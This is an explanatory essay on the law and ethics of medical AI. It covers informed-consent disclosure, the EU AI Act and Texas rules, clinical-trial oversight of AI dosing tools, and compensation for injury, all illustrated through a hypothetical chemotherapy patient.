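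In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-based test for what doctors must disclose. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her obstetrician did not tell her that diabetic mothers face a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. Her son's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. Under the ruling, a doctor must disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, and any others that the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to this particular patient. The doctor must also discuss reasonable alternatives. In 2023 the court added that a doctor may decide which alternatives are reasonable, if a responsible body of medical opinion would support that decision.

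Courts have hardly dealt with medical AI, so the table shows how the tests would probably apply to Ella.

| What happened | What a reasonable doctor would say | What a reasonable patient would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends the standard dose and the doctor agrees | The dose, its risks and the alternatives | The same; the AI's role would rarely change her choice |
| The AI recommends 4,500 mg and the doctor agrees | Also that this is five times the usual dose | Also why the doctor is departing from usual care, which means mentioning the AI |
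| The doctor rejects the AI's advice | Probably nothing about the AI | Depends on which dose the doctor chooses |

If the AI recommends an unusually high dose of 4,500 mg and the doctor prescribes the standard dose, she has chosen ordinary treatment and would have to mention the higher dose only if it was a reasonable alternative. But if the AI recommends the standard dose and the doctor wants to give 4,500 mg, the patient faces an unusual dose that an approved tool advised against. A reasonable patient would probably want to know this, just as she would want to know that a second oncologist disagreed. The physician-based test, which depends on what doctors customarily disclose, offers the patient less because doctors have no settled custom of reporting that an AI recommended something different.

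### One tool among many

Cohen, one of the scholars behind Ella's case, concludes that American informed consent law generally doesn't require doctors to tell patients about their use of AI. A doctor's recommendation may draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles, colleagues' habits and her last thirty patients, and nobody expects her to list them. She also doesn't have to explain how a drug works, which in some cases nobody knows. If AI is just another input to her recommendation, she doesn't have to mention it either.

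Cohen also considers comparisons that favour disclosure. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed a claim by a patient whose chosen surgeon had let colleagues operate in his place. AI starts to resemble a substitute doctor when clinicians adopt its advice automatically. In *Moore v. Regents*, the California Supreme Court held that a doctor should have disclosed his plan to develop a cell line from the patient's spleen. A hospital has a similar conflict of interest if it adopts a dosing tool to save money even though the tool is somewhat worse for patients.

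Cohen's most useful comparison is with a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that answers questions at random. A patient would want to know that her doctor had consulted one, because there is no reason to believe it works. It therefore matters whether the doctor has good grounds to trust the tool, such as trial data or a regulator's review, not whether she can explain it. Oncology-AI has its approvals, but a chatbot the doctor opened on her phone may have nothing comparable.

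A doctor who falsely denies using AI when a patient asks is also in a weaker position. Cohen thinks patients' claims would be more plausible in all these situations, but still far from certain to succeed. Five years later, in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Sara Gerke similarly said that current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases.

### The dispute over disclosure

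Current law doesn't settle what doctors ought to say. In 1989 the physician Howard Brody proposed that doctors should think out loud, in language the patient understands, and answer the questions this raises. If Oncology-AI is the main reason for Ella's dose, not telling her so misleads her about her doctor's reasoning. It also hides the trade-off between toxicity and benefit that the developer built into the software, which Ella might make differently. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, suggest basing doctors' duties on shared decision-making, which would lead Ella and her doctor to discuss this trade-off.

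Disclosure may matter more to patients for whom the tool works less well. Cohen imagines a breast cancer system that gives worse advice to African-American women because its training data included too few of them. *Race in the Machine*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues for reforming informed consent because medical AI probably encodes centuries of unequal treatment of people of colour. If a doctor knows that a tool works less well for patients like Ella, she has a good reason to tell them, because the weakness is close to an ordinary medical risk. Often, though, neither the doctor nor the hospital will know about it.

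One objection to telling patients about AI is that it could overload them. Patients already struggle to tell serious risks from trivial ones, and explaining an AI's role takes more than a sentence. In the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates wanted notice when AI contributes to diagnoses or treatment plans, while physicians worried about overwhelming patients and adding paperwork. Cohen adds that if a tool improves care, drawing attention to it could scare some patients away from good advice.

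Another objection is that disclosure can give false reassurance. In Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London describe "front-door consent", a long form that patients rarely read but must sign to be treated. A line about AI in such a form gives Ella no real choice, yet the hospital may consider the matter dealt with. Spector-Bagdady and London argue that consent cannot replace standards for safety, effectiveness and fairness. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, goes further and rejects the four main arguments for a duty to disclose, which rest on risk, patients' rights, materiality and autonomy. Hatherley also warns that mandatory disclosure could help those responsible for misusing a system avoid accountability.

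These objections are strong reasons not to announce every tool, but weaker reasons not to tell Ella, in two sentences, that software suggested an unusual dose and why her doctor agrees. Disclosure shouldn't be treated as a safety measure, because it risks false reassurance, but that risk doesn't justify withholding this information from her.

### Risk and the power to act

Mello, Char and Xu published a framework in *JAMA* in 2025 that takes this middle course. Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises its two factors: how much physical harm the tool could do, and how far patients can act on what they learn. Applied to Ella's hospital, they might give these results:

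| | Ella can act on the information | Ella can do little with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious risk of harm** | Oncology-AI recommends 4,500 mg: tell her before she agrees | Software watches the ward for sepsis: tell the public that the hospital uses it |
| **Little risk of harm** | Software drafts her doctor's routine messages: add a short label | Software schedules appointments: no individual notice |

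Mello and colleagues want hospitals to be open about which AI tools they use and to involve patients in governing them, even when hospitals do not owe patients individual notice.

The second factor, how much a patient can act on the information, is weak because the hospital partly controls it. If the hospital refuses to offer any alternative to Oncology-AI's dose, Ella can do less with the information, and the framework, applied literally, gives less reason to tell her. It works better if "can act" includes going to another hospital or asking harder questions. The first factor also depends on an honest rating of the risk, and the developer and hospital have an interest in rating it low.

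### What patients say they want

Most patients want to be told when AI is used in their care. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes surveys in which 63% of American adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. Healio's *Most patients want to be notified about use of AI* (2024) reports that women wanted notice more than men did, and white patients more than Black patients.

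Patients also distinguish between uses of AI. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, a small study of heart patients, 28 of 42 said it was important or very important to hear about every use of AI in their care. In discussion, however, some cared about diagnoses, surgery and monitoring but were content not to hear about scheduling or notifications. One participant wanted to know mainly so they would have someone to contact if something went wrong.

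A brief notice may be enough for minor uses of AI. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* found that telling patients about AI's part in a message did not greatly reduce their satisfaction, and that they preferred the shortest statement offered. Patients may react differently when AI helps set a chemotherapy dose than when it helps write a message.

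Few patients are likely to ask about AI in their care without a prompt. In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, a survey at a San Francisco public hospital, only 43% of respondents had heard of AI for diagnosing disease. Only 5% of those invited responded, and most respondents were comfortable with technology, so awareness among all patients may be lower. A rule that protects only those who ask would therefore miss many patients.

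None of these surveys shows that AI use is material in the legal sense, because someone may want to know about the software and still accept the same treatment. Cohen suggests testing this more directly by giving people the same medical recommendation with and without a mention of AI and counting how many change their decision. A court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable for them to change their minds.

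### Legal duties to notify and explain

Some legislatures have passed disclosure rules without waiting for the courts. Under Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act, a deployer must tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

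Neither article would normally help Ella, because both cover only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act (see the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These include emergency triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services. Oncology-AI is high-risk under a different part of the Act, because it is a medical device. A European patient could therefore have a right to know that software ranked her in the emergency department's queue, but not that software chose her chemotherapy dose.

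The duty to notify starts on 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation formally took effect in August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 either, so patients probably can't rely on this right before then. A duty already in force under Article 50 requires developers to design chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

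Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent, but a decision that uses health data is allowed only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. Patients are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved in these decisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, mainly to clarify the exception for contracts, which matters little in hospital care.

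A decision about Ella's treatment may still count as solely automated if her doctor signs the order without any real review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. A patient could make the same argument about a dosing tool whose advice doctors almost never question. Her right to an explanation would then depend on how carefully her doctor had checked the dose, which she can't easily find out.

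Texas has the broadest American disclosure rules. Senate Bill 1188 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell their patients. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* explains that these purposes include recommending treatment based on a patient's records, and that the law doesn't specify how practitioners must do this disclosure. Repeat offenders can lose their licence, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*.

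A second Texas law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires providers to tell patients clearly and conspicuously, by the time care begins, that AI is used in their diagnosis or treatment. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* notes limited exceptions for emergencies. Lawyers at Reed Smith call the wording "clunky" and expect the authorities to require notice that patients are interacting with an AI system. It is therefore somewhat unclear whether the law covers tools that only the doctor sees, although Senate Bill 1188 would cover Oncology-AI anyway.

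Texas Senate Bill 1188 would require Ella's doctor to disclose that she used Oncology-AI, probably even if she rejected its advice, but it would not require her to disclose what the system recommended. If she overrode a warning against 4,500 mg, she might comply by telling Ella only that the clinic uses AI, without mentioning the warning, which is the fact most likely to change Ella's mind.

Since January 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to disclose this and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional reads first are exempt. The rule doesn't cover software that advises doctors. Utah, Illinois and Nevada have laws on AI in mental health care, and the American Medical Association notes that many of the recent state laws include disclosure to patients.

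### Can a patient refuse AI?

Ella can always refuse the dose that Oncology-AI recommends, and she can ask her doctor to work out a dose without the AI. The doctor may agree, but Ella's right to refuse treatment does not entitle her to demand a particular way of practising medicine. A bioinformatician in the focus groups compared the problem to a patient objecting to a surgeon's choice of sutures, which raises the question of whether the surgeon should switch to a type she thinks is worse.

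Cohen considers a future in which no accessible doctor works without AI. Patients could still refuse it, but they might then get no care. Cohen does not find this troubling if AI improves results, since patients have no claim to outdated diagnostic tests either. The argument is weaker if the tool helps patients on average but not patients like Ella, or if the hospital adopted it mainly to save money.

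Refusing AI also has practical limits. A ward cannot easily turn off a sepsis alert for one patient, and a doctor who has already seen a recommended dose cannot forget it. To refuse the tool's influence, Ella would have to hear about it before her doctor opens the recommendation. If the tool has been shown to prevent dosing errors, she should also know that doing without it is a medical risk.

### Why consent does not excuse careless care

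If Ella signs a form saying that she understands her doctor uses AI and accepts the risks, she accepts only the risks that remain when her doctor and hospital do their jobs properly. She does not agree to let her doctor ignore a blood test showing that her kidneys are failing, or to let the hospital keep using a tool it knows is faulty.

Hospitals have also tried to use a patient's signature to avoid liability. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), a hospital had required a patient to give up any negligence claim before being admitted. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the release, partly because someone who needs treatment is in no position to bargain. British legislation also prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. A clear record of what Ella was told can still help the doctor, mainly by rebutting a claim that she was told nothing.

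That claim is harder to win than it may seem. Under a common American formulation that Cohen quotes, Ella must show that the doctor failed to disclose a risk she should have disclosed, that the risk materialised, and that Ella, or a prudent person in her position, would have chosen differently if she had known. The last requirement exists because the claim is for an injury, and telling Ella about the AI would not have prevented that injury if she would have taken the same dose anyway. An emergency can also excuse the doctor for not disclosing the risk.

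Suppose the AI recommended the standard dose for Ella, her doctor agreed, and nobody told her that software was involved. If she had known and objected, her doctor would probably have recommended the same dose without the AI, so a claim based on not being told would fail. If she instead received 4,500 mg on the AI's advice, she could plausibly say that she would have chosen the standard dose. But her strongest complaint would be that nobody told her the dose was five times the usual amount, and she could make that complaint even if no AI had been involved.

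The AI's role matters most if it recommended the standard dose and the doctor gave 4,500 mg after explaining everything to Ella except the AI's recommendation. Ella could then argue that she would have refused the higher dose had she known. She would be saying this after that dose had harmed her, so a court might suspect hindsight. Courts that ask what a prudent person would have done avoid relying on her word alone, but they may rule against a patient who really would have refused. In *Montgomery*, the judges asked what Montgomery herself would have done and concluded that she would have had a caesarean. Ella would also have to show that the standard dose would not have caused the same harm.

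## Oversight, consent and injury in clinical trials that use AI

Suppose Ella's cancer returns and her oncologist offers her a place in a clinical trial. If she joins, a written plan called the protocol will set much of her treatment in advance, partly so that researchers can learn something that will help other patients. In return, she gets protections that ordinary care lacks, including independent review of the protocol, a much longer list of things she must be told and, in Europe, insurance against injury.

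Researchers may test an AI system itself, for instance by randomly assigning patients to doses chosen with or without Oncology-AI. They may also use AI in a trial of a new drug, for instance to choose each participant's dose. A wrong dose is a finding about the AI in the first kind of trial, but in the second it distorts the findings about the drug and can make a good drug look dangerous or useless.

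The main rulebook for drug trials is the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). It was developed by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The guideline's principles and first annex took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025. The second annex, on trials that use home visits, routine care or existing health records, takes effect on 15 January 2027, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. E6(R3) covers only drugs, vaccines and biological products. A trial of dosing software alone follows device law instead, and a trial of a new drug dosed by new software may have to satisfy both E6(R3) and device law.

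### Where AI enters a drug trial

The sponsor is the organisation responsible for the whole trial, usually a drug company or a university. The investigator is the clinician responsible for it at one site.

| Task for the AI | Who must check it | Effect of an unnoticed error on participants | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding eligible patients | Investigator confirms eligibility; sponsor's monitors check those enrolled | An unsuitable patient gets the drug, or a suitable one never hears of the trial | It may not apply to the patients left out |
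| Setting doses | A physician at the site; sponsor tests the software | Overdose, or treatment too weak to work | The drug looks more toxic or less effective than it is |
| Reading endpoints, the outcomes the trial measures | A specialist or an expert committee, if the protocol provides for one | Little, unless the reading also guides treatment | A real effect disappears or a false one appears |
| Spotting adverse events | Investigator judges the cause; sponsor reviews all sites together | They keep taking a drug that is harming them | The drug looks safer than it is |
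| Drafting consent documents | Ethics committee approves the text; investigator explains it | They agree without knowing about a risk | Usually none |

When software searches for eligible patients, staff can correct its wrong selections more easily than its omissions. Suppose 200 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are eligible, and the software selects 180 patients, of whom 150 qualify. Staff read the 180 files and remove the 30 mistakes. The software has also missed 50 eligible patients, whose files are among the 9,820 it rejected, and a random sample of 500 rejected files would contain only two or three of them. It would make more sense to sample the near misses, such as rejected patients who have the cancer being studied. If the missing patients are mostly older, or have thin records because they changed hospitals, the trial will provide less evidence about people like them.

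Errors in reading endpoints can be more subtle. Suppose 40% of patients improve on a drug and 20% on a placebo (a dummy treatment), and the AI misreads one result in ten in either direction. The measured rates will be 42% and 26%, so a true difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 16, which a small trial may not detect. An error that affects only the drug group is worse. If the drug does nothing but change how tissue looks, and the AI mistakes this for improvement in a tenth of the patients who did not improve, the measured rates will be 28% on the drug and 20% on the placebo. Blinding (hiding who got the drug) does not prevent this error, because the misleading change is in the image itself.

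The EMA has accepted AIM-NASH, an AI tool that helps pathologists grade liver biopsies in trials for a fatty-liver disease. The vendor IntuitionLabs notes that pathologists remain responsible for the final reading. To protect the result, some pathologists should grade a sample of biopsies without seeing the software's grade.

When AI software misses an adverse event, safety reporting can be delayed. Investigators must report serious events to the sponsor immediately, but the duty begins only once they reasonably become aware of the event. If software scans the clinic notes and overlooks a hospital admission, it may be weeks before anyone notices. Because the standard is reasonable awareness, a regulator could object that the investigator should not have relied on untested software.

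### What each party must do

A sponsor can hire a company to supply a dosing tool, but under E6(R3) the sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility for participants' safety and the reliability of the data. It has to assess the supplier, document who does what, and make sure the supplier reports incidents that might affect participants. E6(R3) has no chapter on AI, so the rules for computerised systems apply to the tool. The sponsor must make sure the tool is tested before use, including its trial-specific settings and links to other systems. Dosing and dose changes are among the functions that deserve the most careful testing.

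Later changes to the software need testing too, in proportion to their risk. A sponsor whose supplier updates the model every month must either keep one version throughout the trial or repeat the tests. Keeping one version also ensures that participants who join late get the same tool as those who joined early.

Sponsors must also rate each risk by its likelihood, its impact and how easily someone would detect it. Detection deserves particular attention with AI, because staff would notice if a dosing tool crashed but could easily miss a recommendation of 300 mg when the correct dose is 200 mg.

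A qualified physician or, in some cases, a dentist or another professional permitted by local law is responsible for medical decisions about trial participants. The investigator can delegate tasks but must supervise them, and should have sufficient time and enough qualified staff. These rules are more explicit than most rules for ordinary care, but they don't set a minimum time per patient or require the investigator to work out a dose before seeing the software's.

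Blinding can deprive the investigator of information she needs to check the doses an AI tool recommends. For example, if the tool adjusts doses according to the level of the drug in the blood, the protocol may hide those levels from her because they would reveal which participants are on the placebo. She then approves doses without seeing the reason for them. The sponsor can solve this by having a physician or pharmacist outside the site team review the doses with full information. The investigator must still be able to find out quickly what a participant is taking in an emergency.

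An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve the protocol and consent materials before anyone enrols, and reviews the trial again at intervals that depend on the risk. E6(R3) recommends at least five members, including one from outside medical science and one from outside the institution. No member has to understand machine learning, but the committee can invite experts. For Ella's trial, the committee should at least ask how often the tool has recommended unsafe doses in tests, who would notice an unsafe recommendation, and how staff can switch the tool off.

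A data monitoring committee is a group of independent experts who review a trial's accumulating results and advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop it. It may be the only body that can recognise a dosing tool's small, repeated errors. Suppose ten sites each give the drug to 20 people, and a severe side effect is expected in 10% of them. If the tool doubles that rate, a typical site sees four cases instead of two, which looks like chance, but the committee sees 40 instead of 20. E6(R3) says only that the sponsor "may consider" setting up a committee. The sponsor has a strong reason to do so when software sets the doses of a toxic drug.

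### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA has addressed a narrower question, which is when it can trust evidence that an AI model helped to produce. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes that sponsors:

1. define the question the model will help answer
2. define its "context of use", meaning what it does and what other evidence they will use alongside it
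3. assess the risk of relying on it
4. plan how to show that its output is credible
5. carry out the plan
6. document the results and any departures from the plan
7. decide whether the model is adequate for this use

The risk in the third step combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. The FDA's example is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who will go home instead. The model's output alone determines who goes home, so its influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a participant who has the reaction at home may not get proper treatment. If 50 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction and the model identifies 45 of them, the other five would be sent home.

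In a second example, AI checks how full a manufacturer's vials are. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, but the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from each batch. This lowers the model's influence, and the FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

A sponsor could try to lower a dosing tool's rating in the same way, by having an investigator sign off each dose. That sign-off should count for little, because experiments on automation bias show that an investigator who looks at the recommended dose and agrees may add nothing. The measured vials, unlike the sign-off, are separate evidence. A dose that the investigator calculated before seeing the tool's answer would be too.

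The FDA wants more detail in the fourth step when the model is riskier. The plan should describe the model's inputs, outputs and structure, why the sponsor chose the model, and the data used to build it. The data should include enough people who resemble the trial's participants. If the sponsor concludes in the seventh step that the model isn't good enough, the sponsor can add other evidence, test more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model or stop using it for that purpose.

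The draft does not cover the protection of participants, so it does not settle what they must be told. It also excludes AI that reduces office work without affecting patients' safety or the study's reliability. A language model that drafts a consent form is therefore mainly the ethics committee's concern.

The seven steps were still a draft at the end of June 2026, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, which also mentions more than 500 drug submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. Even a final version would be a recommendation, and sponsors could use another method that satisfied the law. The agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer had recently left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes Tala Fakhouri, a contact named in the 2025 draft, as saying it was unclear who was leading the agency's AI work.

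The FDA is also planning a pilot programme on AI in early-phase trials. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics have asked for clearer objectives, specific measures of success and a governance structure.

EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) sets out ten short principles that the EMA and the FDA jointly issued in January 2026. Most repeat familiar advice about documentation, suitable data and monitoring. The eighth is more useful because it calls for testing the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. A sponsor following it would measure how many of the tool's wrong doses investigators correct and how many of its right doses they wrongly change, as well as how accurate the tool is alone. The tenth calls for plain-language information for users and patients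 about what the AI does, how well it performs and where it falls short. The principles are not binding and set no thresholds, but they give an ethics committee a good basis for asking a sponsor for these performance figures.

### Trials that test the AI itself

In the United States, a study of an investigational medical device needs FDA approval before it begins if the device poses a "significant risk", meaning a potential for serious risk to participants' health, safety or welfare. The definition includes devices of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease if they have that potential. The sponsor first judges whether the risk is significant, the ethics committee can disagree, and the FDA makes the final decision.

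For a significant-risk study, the sponsor applies to the FDA for an investigational device exemption. The study may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA objects, but it also needs the ethics committee's approval. A lower-risk study needs only the committee's approval, though the sponsor must still monitor the study, keep records and ensure that investigators obtain consent. Some studies are exempt, including many that use a cleared device as its label describes and some that evaluate non-invasive diagnostic tests whose results doctors confirm by an established method.

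A study of Oncology-AI for its approved purpose would probably not need the FDA's permission. A study that used it to choose doses for a different cancer probably would, since a wrong dose of chemotherapy can kill. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, trained physicians often failed to correct planted errors, which gives reason to doubt any argument by the sponsor that the risk isn't serious because an oncologist approves every dose.

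Researchers can reduce the risk by first running the tool silently. It produces recommendations for real patients, but their doctors never see the output, and the researchers later compare it with what happened. This shows how often the tool would have been wrong or unsafe, but not how doctors would have responded to its advice, so it does not replace a trial.

Three reporting standards are meant to make that human part visible. SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers the protocols of randomised trials of AI, CONSORT-AI (2020) covers their results, and DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies in which clinicians use a system on real patients. Journals can require researchers to follow these standards, although they are not laws.

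Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should identify the version of the AI, explain how its output contributed to decisions, and state what expertise its users needed. They should also report an analysis of its errors or justify not having done one. Under SPIRIT-AI, they should provide much of this information before the trial, which makes it harder to redefine the doctor's role once the results are known. DECIDE-AI calls for more detail on what users did, including how often clinicians agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its advice, and whether the advice changed their minds.

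If researchers also establish which of the AI's recommendations were right, readers can calculate how many of the wrong ones clinicians caught and how many of the right ones they rejected, each as a share of the total. Without these figures, a hospital may learn that patients did better with the AI, but not whether its own doctors, who may be busier or less experienced, can expect the same results.

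### What participants must be told

E6(R3) lists 22 things that the consent discussion and documents should explain where they apply. AI is not one of them, but several can cover it: the experimental aspects of the trial, its procedures, the foreseeable risks and the alternatives. Ella should be told if software sets her dose or decides whether she goes home after it, but she probably doesn't need to be told if software only checks the trial's forms for typing errors.

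Ella's form could briefly state that a computer program will suggest her dose, that a trial doctor will check it, and that researchers have tested the program on the records of 400 past patients but never in a trial. It should also state what happens if she doesn't want the program involved. Under the second annex, sites should also explain which data the trial collects, how researchers may use them and who can see personal information. This explanation matters if records go to the AI's developer.

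The duty to keep participants informed continues after they sign the consent form. If the sponsor discovers during the trial that the AI tool performs badly in patients with poor kidney function, participants should be told promptly about anything that could affect their willingness to continue, and some may need to consent again. These duties are much more specific than the general tests for disclosure in ordinary care.

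### Research without individual consent

An emergency may leave no time to seek consent. If an unconscious patient has no representative available, E6(R3) allows enrolment under safeguards that an ethics committee has approved. Researchers must then tell the patient or a representative about the trial as soon as possible. American rules for such trials are stricter. They require, among other things, that the condition be life-threatening, that existing treatments be unproven or unsatisfactory, and that researchers consult the community beforehand.

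Outside emergencies, an American ethics committee can waive or alter consent if all of these conditions hold:

- The study poses no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination.
- Researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If it uses identifiable information, they could not practicably use anonymous information instead.
- The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
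- Participants get relevant information afterwards where appropriate.

The FDA adopted these conditions for the studies it regulates in a rule that took effect in January 2024. They suit a silent test on existing records but not a trial of an experimental chemotherapy dose, even if asking for consent would be slow and expensive.

The hardest cases arise when researchers randomise whole wards or clinics. They often have good reason to, because a doctor who sees AI advice for one patient may then treat other patients differently. The EAGLE trial at the Mayo Clinic, for example, randomised 120 primary care teams. Half received an AI's reading of routine electrocardiograms, which was meant to detect hearts that pump weakly.

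Suppose a hospital assigns ten wards to use a sepsis alert and ten to work without it. A patient arrives on a ward that already has the alert, and staff can't easily ignore it for her alone. She can refuse to let researchers use her data, but she will still be part of the experiment. Under the Ottawa Statement, a 2012 set of ethical guidelines for such trials, the ward's manager can agree to the ward taking part but can't consent for the patients. The statement also treats professionals as research participants if the study intervenes on them, so nurses and doctors may need to consent if researchers record how they respond to the alert.

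A waiver is easier to defend if the alert only adds information and all usual checks continue than if the hospital plans to reduce nurses' rounds on the wards with the alert, because patients there would lose a protection. The ethics committee therefore has to review what staff will stop doing as well as the software. Even with a waiver, the hospital can put up notices, explain the study at admission and let patients withhold their data.

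In the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, women learned about the study in their invitation to screening, and the researchers randomised those who did not opt out. The opt-out made it feasible to include more than 100,000 women and kept the trial close to ordinary screening. If the researchers had asked for written consent, the women who agreed might have differed from those who usually attend.

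Under the opt-out model, a woman who did not read the invitation carefully was in the trial without knowing it, and her silence is poor evidence that she agreed. The risk was also not obviously trivial, because one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms in the AI group, and the trial was partly meant to find out whether this would miss cancers. But a radiologist still read every image, earlier studies had been encouraging, and any woman could refuse, so an opt-out seems reasonable. It would have been much harder to justify if the AI had cleared images without a radiologist.

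### Who pays for an injury

Article 76 of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation requires each member state to have a system for compensating participants for damage caused by taking part in a drug trial. The system can be insurance, a guarantee or something equivalent, and it must suit the nature and extent of the risk. Sponsors and investigators must use it, although low-intervention trials need no extra cover if an existing scheme covers the possible damage. The Medical Device Regulation has a similar rule for device studies, so participants are protected whether the trial tests a drug or software that counts as a medical device.

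Article 76 leaves the details to member states. German law requires insurance that pays even if nobody else is liable, with cover of at least €500,000 for a death or permanent inability to work. A participant still has to connect her injury to the trial, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or work out whether the drug or the algorithm was at fault.

The general American rule requires researchers to tell participants in studies with more than minimal risk whether compensation and medical treatment are available if they are injured, and what these consist of or where to find out more. A sponsor can comply by stating that it offers no compensation. Some sponsors and universities promise to pay for treatment anyway, but others leave the participant or her health insurer to pay.

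E6(R3) doesn't remove this difference, because it leaves treatment costs and compensation to local law. It does prohibit consent documents that make participants give up legal rights or that release anyone from liability for negligence. Where local law requires it, the sponsor must also insure or indemnify the investigator against claims, except those arising from malpractice or negligence.

### When the tool gives Ella too much

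Suppose Ella joins a trial of a new cancer drug. An AI tool recommends each dose from the participant's weight, blood counts and kidney function, and an investigator approves it. Ella's kidney function has declined, but the link between the central laboratory and the tool has failed, so the tool uses a result from six weeks earlier. It recommends 300 mg. With the new result, it would have recommended 200 mg. The investigator approves the 300 mg dose, and ten days later Ella is in hospital with a serious infection because the drug has suppressed her white blood cells.

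The sponsor should have ensured that someone tested the link before the trial, since E6(R3) specifically covers connections between systems. It should also have planned for a failure, for example by having the tool refuse to recommend a dose without a recent kidney result. If the supplier had heard of the same fault at another site and didn't tell the sponsor, it failed in its duty to report incidents. The ethics committee should have known from the protocol that a program would recommend the doses of a toxic drug, though it isn't expected to test software.

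The investigator's accountability depends on whether the new result had reached her. She is responsible for reviewing laboratory data that affect a participant's treatment, and the sponsor is responsible for giving her timely access to them. If the result was in Ella's file and the investigator approved 300 mg without checking it, she failed to meet her responsibility. If the result had not left the sponsor's system, the sponsor failed first. The case is hardest to judge if the screen showed the old kidney value without its date, because the sponsor's display was misleading but a careful investigator might still have asked how old the value was.

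Once Ella falls ill, the investigator must make sure she gets proper care and immediately report the event to the sponsor, with an opinion on its cause. The sponsor has to remove the danger at every site, perhaps by switching off the tool and having pharmacists calculate doses. Sites can do this before the ethics committee approves a change to the protocol, because the rules allow departures from the protocol that eliminate an immediate hazard. A data monitoring committee, if the trial has one, should look for other participants with the same pattern. Participants still taking the drug should be told about the fault.

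Ella's reaction may not trigger one of the usual safety reports. Sponsors must rapidly report serious reactions that are suspected and unexpected to regulators, but a fall in white blood cells may already be listed as a known effect of the drug. Her reaction would then count as expected, even though a new software fault caused it. The sponsor would have to recognise the fault as an urgent safety issue and report it separately.

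The overdose also affects the trial's result. Counting Ella's infection may make the drug look more toxic than it would be at the right dose. But if the sponsor drops overdosed participants after seeing how they fared, the drug can look safer than it is. Under E6(R3), sponsors should define in advance which participants they will exclude from an analysis and document any later change. The most informative report would include Ella in the main analysis and show separately what happened to participants who got the intended dose.

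In Germany, the trial's insurance should compensate Ella if she can show that the trial caused her injury, even while the sponsor, supplier and investigator argue about the missing kidney result. In the United States, she would first have to check her consent form. If it provides only for emergency treatment, she may have to sue for her lost earnings and other losses, and whom she can successfully sue could depend on when the investigator received that result.

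## When following or rejecting AI advice is negligent

Outside a clinical trial, Ella can't claim on trial insurance, so she usually has to prove negligence to get compensation from her doctor. The law firm A&O Shearman lists foreseeability of this kind of loss as a requirement, alongside duty, breach and causation.

Ella can easily prove the duty, because doctors owe one to their patients with or without AI. She must also have suffered damage. A doctor who approves a dose without reading it has been careless, but if the dose works, Ella has nothing to claim for. Damage is harder to establish when carelessness only worsens a poor outlook. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delayed diagnosis cut a lymphoma patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment.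 Many American states allow partial compensation for a lost chance like his.

### How courts judge breach

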